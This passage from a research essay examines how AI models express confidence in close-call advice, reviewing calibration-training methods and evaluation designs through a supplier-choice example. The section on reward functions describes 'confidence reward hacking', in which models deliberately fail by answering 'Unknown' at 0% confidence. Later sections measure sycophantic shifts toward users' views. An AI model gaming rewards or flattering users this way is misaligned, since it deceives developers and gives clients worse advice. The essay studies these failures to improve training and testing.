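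*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if explaining always raised confidence. But easy questions need less reasoning, so the finding does not mean that making a model write more would make it less confident.

The wording of the reasoning may also matter. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases associated with high confidence in seven models, and found that these surprisingly included "perhaps" and "wait" in certain combinations. Telling the models to avoid the five most strongly associated phrases reduced calibration error in six of them, but telling them to use the same phrases reduced it in five, so the presence of an instruction may have mattered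 more than the phrases. Either way, how often an assistant writes "perhaps" in its reasoning is a poor guide to how unsure it is.

### Confidence that comes from tuning

Some of a model's confidence comes from being trained as an assistant and has little to do with what it has just written. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They held the model's answer fixed and asked the model how likely it was to be correct, without showing it any explanation. Stated confidence was higher after tuning for all three models on each of three sets of multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions, it rose from 49% to 90% while accuracy stayed at 82%.

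In that example the increase improved calibration, because the untuned model had been badly underconfident. Across the nine comparisons, stated confidence became better calibrated in six and worse in three, while the models' internal probabilities became worse calibrated in all nine. A tuned model's stated confidence may be 90% whether or not it has explained anything, so an experiment on explaining has to compare the same model with and without explanations.

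Tuning also made a model's five explanations of the same answer more alike. If the packaging firm asks an assistant three times and gets the same reasons for A each time, the firm has learned less than it would from three independent advisers who agreed.

### Explaining a mistake

An assistant may explain its mistakes well and still have poor judgement. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. After revealing who wrote what, Lee asked the models to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, with words such as "stereotyping" in 68 of 114. Yet in the basic version of the task, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%, compared with 33% for random guessing) and the highest average confidence (88%).

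Each trial took place in a new session, so an explanation could not influence later guesses. The study therefore did not test whether explaining a mistake improves a model's next judgement. Lee suggests testing this by giving the model another round in the same session. The study also used only three texts, so its results may not generalise well to other tasks. They are still a reason not to trust an assistant's next recommendation just because it apologised convincingly for the last one.

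### Arguing for one side

Debates are closer to the situation of an adviser who has to defend a recommendation. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates between ten models. After each of three rounds, each model privately rated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100%, but both sides tended to expect to win.

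The models' confidence may have risen because of their own arguments, or it may have been too high from the start. A model could also rate its chance of winning a debate higher than the chance that its side is right. For example, it might put its chance of persuading a judge that A is the better supplier at 80%, but the chance that A will be cheaper at 55%. An experiment on advice would have to ask models about the suppliers themselves.

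### An experiment on justification

A better test would give a model the same close call with and without an instruction to justify its choice. Researchers could generate supplier files from a simulation, so they would know the correct probability for each file. Most files should be close calls, with some clear decisions to check that the model can tell the difference.

The model would first choose a supplier and state a probability. The researchers would then copy the conversation several times, continue each copy differently, and ask for the probability again:

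| What comes before the second estimate | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether asking twice changes the estimate |
| The model writes about an unrelated subject at similar length | Whether writing more text changes it |
| The model justifies its choice to the client | Whether justifying the choice raises confidence |
| The model reads the same justification, presented as another adviser's | Whether the arguments persuade the model when they are not its own |
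| The model writes the best case for the other supplier | Whether opposing reasons make confidence more realistic, as they did in people |

If the model's confidence rose only after it justified its own choice, that would be good evidence of bolstering. If confidence rose just as much when the model read the same justification presented as another adviser's, the arguments themselves would be the more likely cause. Every copy starts from the same choice, so a change of supplier could not be mistaken for a change in confidence.

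The researchers should also use the simulation to measure whether the model's reasons are balanced, because a model could repeat "55%" while leaving out the case for B. Suppose the odds that A will be cheaper are 2 to 1 based on the price quotes alone, but 1.22 to 1, or 55%, once the delivery record is included. A justification that mentions only the quotes would support a figure of 67%, overstating the case by 12 percentage points even if every sentence is true. Researchers could also record how firmly the model tells the client to act, such as whether it recommends a one-year or a three-year contract.

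The experiment does not need to be large. If the effect of justifying a choice varied between files with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 70 files would give an 80% chance of detecting an average increase of 5 points. Detecting an increase of 2 points would take about 440 files.

A second version could test accountability by telling the model, before it chooses, that it will have to justify its advice. Some files would include the client's preference for one supplier. This would show whether the model, like people, considers more objections when it doesn't know what the client wants, and whether it moves towards the client's view when it knows that view.

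Running both versions on the same model before and after RLHF would help separate bolstering from the effects of a reward for persuasion. If justifying a choice raised confidence even before RLHF, the model might have learned this from human writing, in which people usually argue for what they have already decided. If the effect appeared only after RLHF, developers would have reason to look for its cause in the reward.

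## Can training reward honest statements of a small edge?

Training can reward an honest probability, at least when developers can check the answer. Several methods have made small language models much better calibrated on factual and mathematical questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. But most of these methods score only the stated number, so an assistant could give an accurate 55% and still oversell supplier A in the sentences around it. Developers could reward the advice as a whole, but there is much less evidence that this works.

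### What developers ask for

Under Forethought's draft guidance, an assistant should advise the user and leave the decision to them. It should make recommendations, suggest options the user has missed, and ask whether the user should make a very consequential decision quickly or alone. It can also raise considerations of its own, but openly and without pushing. In one sample conversation, an executive asks how to divide computing power between teams. The assistant favours a larger share for one team and discloses that its reasons include benefits to society as well as to the company. The guidance contains no rule for stating probabilities or the size of an advantage, and its author calls the conclusions very tentative.

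In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Anthropic counts selective emphasis as deception, and deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. Both the overstated and the evasive supplier advice would fall short of this standard.

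In October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to preventing the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts the company's announcements, records an update on 29 October 2026 that reorganised the spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style guidance, possibly including the old advice to avoid percentages unless asked.

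A written standard does not train a model by itself. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and explain that the company is still bringing its systems closer to it. Developers also need a reward that reflects the standard, which is easiest to design for confidence because the assistant can state its confidence as a number.

### Rewarding the answer and the probability together

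Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

> R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the Brier score, so the model does best by reporting its true probability of being right, p. The average penalty is then p(1 − p), and the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

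Suppose a developer applied this reward to the packaging suppliers, and counted a recommendation as correct if the recommended supplier turned out cheaper:

| Advice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A, with 55% confidence | 0.3025 |
| A, with 50% confidence | 0.3000 |
| A, with 80% confidence | 0.2400 |
| A, with 100% confidence | 0.1000 |
| B, with 45% confidence | 0.2025 |
| No recommendation, with 0% confidence | 0.0000 |

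The honest recommendation receives the highest reward, and the evasive one receives none. The reward trains the model to choose A much more effectively than it trains it to state the exact probability, because an answer of 50% receives almost as much reward as 55%.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer on incomplete evidence. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

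| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the model was trained on mathematics instead, RLCR gave a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematical questions, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training. Accuracy was about 73% with both methods.

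The improvement on unfamiliar questions is real, but an average error of 21 percentage points is still far too large for judging small edges. An adviser with that much error could easily describe a 55% chance as 75%. The researchers also found that, on these questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. The packaging firm could check for this by asking separately how likely each supplier is to be cheaper and seeing whether the answers add up to more than 100%.

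### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues had a model answer first, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence statement that followed. They used a logarithmic reward, ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Before any rescaling, the penalty for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is 4.6 under the logarithmic rule and 0.98 under the Brier score.

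On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, training reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Resolution also improved, as the chance that the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. Calibration error also fell on medical exam questions, which the model had not trained on (0.448 before, 0.115 after), but it did not fall on common-sense questions (0.282 before, 0.293 after).

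The model reported its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, so it could not have reported 55%. Rounding to 50% would have erased this small edge, and rounding to 60% would have doubled it. A finer scale would easily fix this, but these results do not show whether a model could use one well.

### Correcting the reward model

Both methods need an answer key. RLHF usually relies on a reward model instead, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections.

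One approach was to retrain the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The training data were pairs of answers that people had already compared, with a high or low confidence score added to each answer.

The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

> adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below.

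With Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, calibration error was 0.173 after standard RLHF, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted score. Accuracy was 76% to 77% in all three cases. On school mathematics problems that the models had to answer without showing their working, accuracy was about 11%, and calibration error stayed above 0.80 with either correction.

The adjusted reward is not a proper scoring rule, which matters for close calls. Because it is linear in s, a model that expects its answer to score even slightly above average does best by claiming certainty. The plain-distance penalty has the same flaw. The trained model evidently did not claim certainty every time, since that would have produced a calibration error of about 0.23 on the common-sense questions, but longer training could push it closer to doing so. The adjustment hardly changed resolution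 on those questions, as the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 58% of the time with or without it.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both corrections on TriviaQA and found calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as their untrained model's. The corrected models were also less accurate than the untrained one, so the comparison may not have been fair.

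Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They fed each reward model the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and calculated the average difference in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. This difference gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that component from the activations h before the model calculated its score:

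> corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the component completely. After the correction, reward models tended to score the plain wording higher when they had identified the right answer and the hedged wording higher when they had not. Their average accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

The correction can also remove useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and measured how well each reward model's favoured label matched its accuracy. Removing the relevant directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A half-strength correction left the second model's correlation almost unchanged. They did not train an assistant with the corrected rewards. A developer who did so would need to check that the assistant had not become evasive,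 because the correction made reward models score hedged wording higher in general.

### When a reward pays a model to fail

A reward for calibration alone can favour wrong answers. If a developer used only the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score on every question by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Asked which of two suppliers is cheaper, for example, it could answer "unknown" with 0% confidence. Recommending B with 0% confidence would not guarantee a perfect score, because B has a 45% chance of being cheaper.

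Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Adding a reward for correct answers prevents it only if calibration does not carry too much weight. With a weight of k on the Brier score, the reward becomes

> R = 1[correct] − k(q − 1[correct])²

and a model that reports its confidence honestly earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. Failing on purpose with 0% confidence always earns 0. When k is more than 1, failure therefore pays better than an honest attempt whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. With k at 2, that means any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. With k at 3, the threshold is 67%, and an honest 55% recommendation of supplier A earns −0.19. A correctness reward plus an unweighted logarithmic score has a threshold of about 65%, and the same recommendation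 earns −0.14.

A badly designed reward would therefore teach a model to give up on close calls sooner than on most other decisions. The result would look like ordinary over-hedging to the packaging firm.

The developer can prevent this by using a proper scoring rule under which a right answer with confidence close to zero earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. Tan and colleagues prove this by showing that, when a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward changes with p at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. This gap grows with confidence, so if it is at least zero when confidence is close to zero, it stays that way at every higher confidence, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

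For the Brier version, the gap at zero confidence is 1 − k, so k can be at most 1, which is the value RLCR uses. The logarithmic score has no safe weight if the model can state a confidence arbitrarily close to zero, because the penalty for a right answer then has no limit. Developers can avoid this by limiting confidence to a range from just above 0% to just below 100% and using a small enough weight. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem because the model cannot change its answer to suit its confidence.

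Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and measured its accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
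| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the hackable rewards, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, and some of its answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With k at 2, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, so a developer who tested only on the second set would have missed the drop.

Developers who worry more about overstating than understating can choose a proper scoring rule that penalises overstating more. One rule that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated probability of being right. If the true probability is 55%, stating 55% still earns the highest expected reward. Claiming 75% lowers expected reward by 0.065 and claiming 35% lowers it by 0.035, while under RLCR's reward either claim lowers it by 0.040. The rule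 may make training harder, though. On the easier problems in one mathematics dataset, the model's accuracy was 33% with this rule and 53% with a correctness-only reward.

### What makes advice correct?

All these calculations assume that the developer can tell whether an answer is right, which is often impossible with advice. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that their method could instead use an AI judge or a reward model trained on human preferences to assess answers. But the assistant would then learn to predict approval. If a judge approved of 80% of recommendations like "Go with A", a stated confidence of 80% would be perfectly calibrated to the judge's approval, even if A was the cheaper supplier only 55% of the time.

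Developers would do better to score a claim they can check against the outcome, such as "A will cost less than B over the year, including the cost of late deliveries". Researchers already train models to forecast events this way, as in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* by Turtel and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues cite. Developers can avoid waiting a year for each result by using past decisions whose outcomes the model has not seen.

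For small edges, luck is a bigger problem than delay. An honest estimate of 55% beats 50% on the Brier score by an average of only about a twentieth of the typical random variation in a single case. Against 80%, the fraction is about a quarter. Training on outcomes should therefore stop a model from saying 80% long before it teaches the model to tell 55% from 50%.

A detail of the training algorithm can also reverse the incentive. A popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and rewards answers that score above the group's average. It often also divides the scores by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes one recommendation of A at 55% and another at 80%. Under the Brier score, the 80% version is ahead by 0.16 if A proves cheaper and behind by 0.34 if it does not, so the honest version does better on average.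 Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, so the 80% version does better on average because it is ahead 55% of the time. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes this problem in its subtitle, "GRPO Induces Overconfidence for Stochastic Outcomes". Tan and colleagues trained their models without the division.

Another option is to train on simulated supplier files, like those in the proposed experiment on justification, and use (q − p)² as the penalty, where p is the file's true probability. Luck then wouldn't affect the score. But a model might learn the simulation's patterns and do worse with real suppliers. This risk seems serious because RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar datasets as on HotpotQA.

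### A calibrated number in persuasive prose

RLCR would give the same reward to the honest supplier advice and to this version:

> A is the stronger supplier and could save you $100,000. I would lock in a three-year contract now. Confidence: 55%.

If the developer also trained the assistant on human approval, that reward would favour persuasive sentences, while the scoring rule would correct only the number at the end of the reply. A client who skipped the number would still get overstated advice.

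A developer could close this gap by basing the assistant's reward on what a reader concludes from the advice. A second model, acting as the client, would read the advice without seeing the supplier files. It would state the probability that A will be cheaper, the average saving it expects and the contract it would sign. The developer would score these conclusions against the outcome or the simulation. An assistant that wrote "55%" would then lose reward if its other sentences convinced the reader that the chance was 80%.

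The closest method is LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024). Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe it as a simulated conversation in which a speaker model learns from how a listener model interprets its expressions of confidence. They report that LACIE had a calibration error of 0.12 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.35 for their own untrained model and 0.02 for *Rewarding Doubt*. This is encouraging because LACIE trains the kind of language that people read. But trivia questions have definite answers, and the readers did not have to choose a contract.

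Whether training rewards overstatement depends heavily on the reader's task. Suppose the assistant gained a point when the reader accepted a recommendation that proved right, lost a point when the reader accepted one that proved wrong, and scored nothing when the reader rejected it. A recommendation with a 55% chance of being right would earn 0.10 points on average if the reader always accepted it and 0.05 if the reader accepted it half the time. The assistant would therefore score best by being as persuasive as possible about every option with a better than even chance of being right. Asking the reader for a probability instead of a decision removes this incentive.

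Readers can also misjudge honest advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tend to ignore advice given with only moderate confidence. If a simulated reader similarly took "55%" to mean 51%, the assistant could improve its score by saying "70%". The developer would therefore need to score the stated probability directly, as well as the reader's conclusion. The assistant might also find phrases that score well with the simulated reader but mislead people, so the developer would have to repeat the test periodically with human readers.

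### Rewarding the case for the other option

Scoring the reader's conclusions would also discourage the assistant from leaving out the case for B. In the earlier example, a reader who hears only about the price quotes will probably settle near 67% instead of 55%. That adds about 0.014 to the expected Brier score, more than five times as much as saying 50% instead of 55% would add.

A developer could instead give the assistant credit for stating the best reason against its recommendation. The assistant might then offer a token objection, which did not improve calibration in Koriat and colleagues' experiments with people. To check for this, the developer could delete the objection and see whether the reader's probability or choice of contract changes. The assistant would get no credit for "B also has its merits", because deleting it would change neither. It would probably get credit for "B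 is late less often, and one late delivery in the busy season could cost more than A saves all year".

The evidence that making a case for the other answer would help a model is indirect. Damani and colleagues had their models write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a probability. Removing the analysis raised calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 in the model trained with RLCR. Adding it to a model trained only for correctness reduced error from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis helped, but the calibration reward made far more difference. The models could write about any kind of doubt, so the experiment does not show how well a specific case for the other answer would work.

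### When the client's values decide

Some close calls depend on what the client cares about. Suppose many firms are choosing between the same two suppliers, and A is better for half of them by an average of $10,000 a year. For the other half, a late delivery would stop the production line. This risk adds an average of $30,000 a year to the cost of choosing A, so B is better for them by $20,000. If an assistant recommends A to every firm and they follow the advice, they will be $5,000 a year worse off on average than if they had all chosen B. If it recommends "A, unless a late delivery would stop your production line", they will be $5,000 better off.

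A developer could reward this by testing each piece of advice on several simulated clients with different costs and averaging the results. The assistant would then have a reason to state the condition its recommendation depends on, or to ask about it first. If each question slightly reduced the reward, the assistant would also learn not to ask when it would recommend A whatever the client said.

The reward schemes that Tan and colleagues analyse cannot reward honest statements of a small edge, because they mark a single answer as completely right or completely wrong. The researchers also leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with 100% confidence or make a guess with confidence near 0%. A recommendation with a condition attached would be more useful to the packaging firm than either response.

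Advice is harder to reward when people disagree about what counts as a good result, as they do about whether to raise a tax. A developer who scored the conclusion would train the assistant to share the developer's values. The developer could still score the factual forecasts, such as how much revenue the tax would raise. The developer could also check that the assistant makes clear which value judgement its recommendation depends on, as in Forethought's example about computing power.

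## How can an evaluation score "slightly favourable" advice?

An evaluation can score slightly favourable advice by using decisions whose true odds the testers know and comparing those odds with the ones a reader infers from the advice. Judging each recommendation by its outcome works badly, because sound advice on a close decision often fails and the client rarely learns how the other option would have turned out. Testing calibration alone does not work either, since an assistant can pass by giving the same cautious figure every time. The test must therefore include clear decisions as well as close ones, and its score must fall when the assistant overstates the case or refuses to choose.

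### How many outcomes it takes

If an adviser's recommendations each have a 53% chance of being the better choice, a manager who marks each one right or wrong will mostly be recording luck.

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to separate luck from skill. Let p₀ be the success rate the tester wants to rule out and p₁ the true rate. For a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number is roughly

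> n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

| What the tester wants to show | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| A 53% success rate is better than chance | 2,200 |
| A claimed 55% is really 53% | 4,900 |
| A claimed 60% is really 53% | 390 |
| A claimed 70% is really 53% | 60 |
| A claimed 80% is really 53% | 20 |

Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to tell them apart. Large overstatements are therefore much easier to detect than skill. A tester would need about 60 cases to catch an adviser who calls a 53% chance "70%", but thousands to catch one who calls it "55%".

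### The result of the rejected option

A popular assistant may give advice on 2,200 close decisions in a day, but the outcomes are hard to collect. If the packaging firm signs with supplier A, it learns what A costs but not what B would have cost. It might blame the assistant for an expensive year when B would have been even more expensive. The firm may also follow only the advice that sounds confident, so the record leaves out the hedged recommendations.

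Choosing suppliers at random would allow a fair comparison, but it would require many firms. If each firm used one randomly chosen supplier, and costs varied between firms with a standard deviation of $100,000, testers would need about 3,100 firms to detect A's average advantage of $10,000. They would need about 780 if they could see both suppliers' costs for every firm.

### Passing a calibration test by always hedging

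An adviser who always gives the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope.

On a limited number of cases, this adviser can look better calibrated than an honest one. Suppose the true chance is 60% in 100 cases and 50% in another 100. An honest adviser who gives the true chance each time will have an average measured calibration error of about 3.9 percentage points, purely through luck. An adviser who always says "55%" will average about 2.8 points, because luck evens out more in one group of 200 than in two groups of 100. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that always giving the overall success rate had this advantage on every previously known calibration measure.

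*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that a constant answer always scores 0 on resolution, so this measure exposes an adviser who gives the same probability for every case. However, the test must include cases that warrant different probabilities. If 53% were the right estimate for every case, the constant answer would be correct, and no score could distinguish an adviser who had studied the files from one who had not.

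The difference matters to clients because more informative predictions let people fit decisions to their own stakes, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out. Suppose switching to supplier A costs a firm $12,000 in paperwork. If the switch has a 60% chance of saving $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing $100,000, the average gain is $20,000, which is more than the paperwork costs. If the chances are 50% each, the average gain is zero.

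| Adviser | What the firm does | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Says 60% or 50%, correctly | Switches in half the cases | $4,000 |
| Always says 55% | Never switches | $0 |
| Always says 80% | Always switches | −$2,000 |

Testers should also report results for close and clear cases separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half are events with a 5% chance. Perfect forecasts of the 5% events would improve the average Brier score only from about 0.149 to 0.125, because the coin tosses account for most of the score.

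### Finding cases with a known edge

Simulated supplier files have known probabilities, so luck does not affect the score. Withheld data, meaning real results that the assistant has not seen, are more realistic but contain only outcomes, not probabilities, so testers need many more cases.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this second kind, with 6,000 cases from three areas of biology. Each case has a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a gene less active in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers hold back the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly.

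Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. Yet their Brier scores were no better than that of a forecaster who always said "50%", so a tester who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the models had learned nothing from the evidence. The scores were poor largely because the models gave hypotheses too low a chance of being true. Exactly half were true by design, and the models may have expected fewer. Telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

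Testers can also write cases in matched pairs, one close and one settled, that differ in a single respect. For the packaging firm, the close case might include one quarter's price quotes, while the settled case might include three years of invoices that leave little doubt about A. An assistant that always hedges or always sounds certain will fail one of the two cases.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) used a similar design with five levels of evidence. The 45 invented patients had memory problems that pointed to Alzheimer's disease, to depression or to neither. GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model, averaged 85% confidence when the evidence was strong and clear, and 70% when it was evenly balanced. Its answers to the balanced cases all included a request for more information, so a test that recorded only this request would have missed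 the inflated confidence.

### Does confidence follow the evidence?

Testers can extend pairs into a series by adding one piece of evidence at a time. Confidence in A should rise when the new evidence favours A, fall when it favours B, and stay the same when it is irrelevant.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, October 2026) proves that calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose A has a 55% chance of being cheaper given one quarter's quotes, and a 65% chance once the second quarter's arrive. An assistant that says "60%" both times is right on average but has ignored the new quotes. The proof splits a model's squared error into the error in its average confidence for a problem and the error in how its confidence changes with the evidence. Here the first part is zero and the second is 0.0025, the same squared error as saying "50%" when the chance is 55%.

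The researchers tested this on questions whose answers required three linked paragraphs. Given only the first two, an untrained model estimated a 71% chance of answering correctly, but its actual success rate was 6%. Its confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, whether or not the question had become answerable. The researchers then trained models to predict their own success rates from many different combinations of evidence, and the estimate for the first two paragraphs fell to 16%. An assistant that behaved like the untrained model would become more confident in A as pages were added to the firm's file, even if the new pages didn't help settle the question.

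Igoe and colleagues also measured whether models revised their estimates by the right amount. They compared each change in a model's log-odds with how much more often the hypothesis then proved true. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size, and a lower slope means they were too large. Every model they tested had a slope below 1, and the lowest was 0.13, for an untrained open model answering without reasoning. At that slope, evidence that should move an estimate from 50% to 55% would typically move it to about 82%, so a model can overstate a small edge just by updating too far on one fact. A version of that model trained on the Brier score had a slope of 0.89.

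The order of the evidence should make no difference, so testers should shuffle it. One of the trained models gave extra weight to whatever came first, enough to turn 55% into about 61%.

### What probability does the prose convey?

As in training, the test should score what a reader concludes from the advice as well as the number the assistant states. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a text's calibration by the accuracy of the forecasts readers make after reading it.

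In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) ask two AI judges what someone who wrote the text would consider a fair bet on the claim. If the two answers are within 20 percentage points of each other, they average them; otherwise, they discard the text. The judges' estimates correlated well with those of human readers (0.77).

The evaluation would need some changes to handle small edges. Judges who read the same advice as 55% and 75% would count as agreeing, so only averages over many answers could reveal a modest overstatement. Discarding texts on which the judges disagree could also remove evasive advice, which is probably the hardest to read as a probability. The reader should judge the quality of the evidence as well as the expected saving and the contract. Asking the assistant to rate its own evidence is a poor substitute, since *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable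 from language model representations* warns against treating models' stated grades as measures of the evidence's strength.

A dictionary in which "likely" always means 70% would take less work than using a reader, but it would be less accurate. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that various hedged answers conveyed. The average range was 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Phrases expressing high certainty conveyed less confidence in Japanese than in most of the other languages. The firm cannot tell from a word with a range of 23 points whether A's chance is 50% or 55%.

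Models do not use these words precisely either. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement from how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted it, then averaged that confidence for each phrase, such as "I think". Depending on the model, these averages differed from its confidence by 8 to 16 points on new questions of the same kind, and by 12 to 29 points on other kinds of questions.

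The averages for different phrases were also close together. Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out unhedged statements. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "probably" or "likely".

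Numbers avoid the ambiguity of words, but they vary with how the question is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models about the same answers using equivalent questions with different wording. Stated confidence changed by an average of 4 to 8 points, as much as the difference between even odds and slightly favourable odds. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that stated numbers were less well calibrated than confidence expressed in words. Testers should therefore ask for the probability in several ways and average the results.

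Asking for the recommendation itself several times is less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In Meyer and colleagues' small study, the original answer was wrong in 17 cases, and in six of those, three further attempts all gave the same answer. For the same reason, the internal confidence in Liu and Cohan's study measures consistency, not how likely a model is to be right.

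### Swapping the options

Testers can swap supplier A's and supplier B's records to check whether an assistant argues equally hard for either one. If the original file supports A at 55%, the swapped file supports B at 55%, and the advice should be the same with the names reversed. If readers put A at 70% after the first answer and B at 55% after the second, something other than the evidence is helping A, such as its name or its place in the list. Testers can also count the reasons in each answer and check whether both answers mention the chosen supplier's late deliveries.

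Another swap changes what the client seems to want. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented a small, older model with both sides of 25 topics. On seven topics, including whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, so this was a stable preference. Testing only one side would have made this preference look like flattery.

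Botas and colleagues measured how far models' expressed belief in factual claims moved with the user's. In ordinary conversation, the flagship models ranged from barely moving (Claude Fable 5) to moving 28% as far as the user in log-odds (GLM-5.2). When users assigned a task that took a claim for granted, the range was 17% to 70%. Suppose an assistant would convey 55% confidence in A to a neutral client. If it moved 28% as far as the client, it would convey about 64% to a client who sounded 80% sure of A. If it moved 70% as far, it would convey about 76%. A request to "write the board a memo recommending A" may therefore be a harder test than "Which supplier should we choose?"

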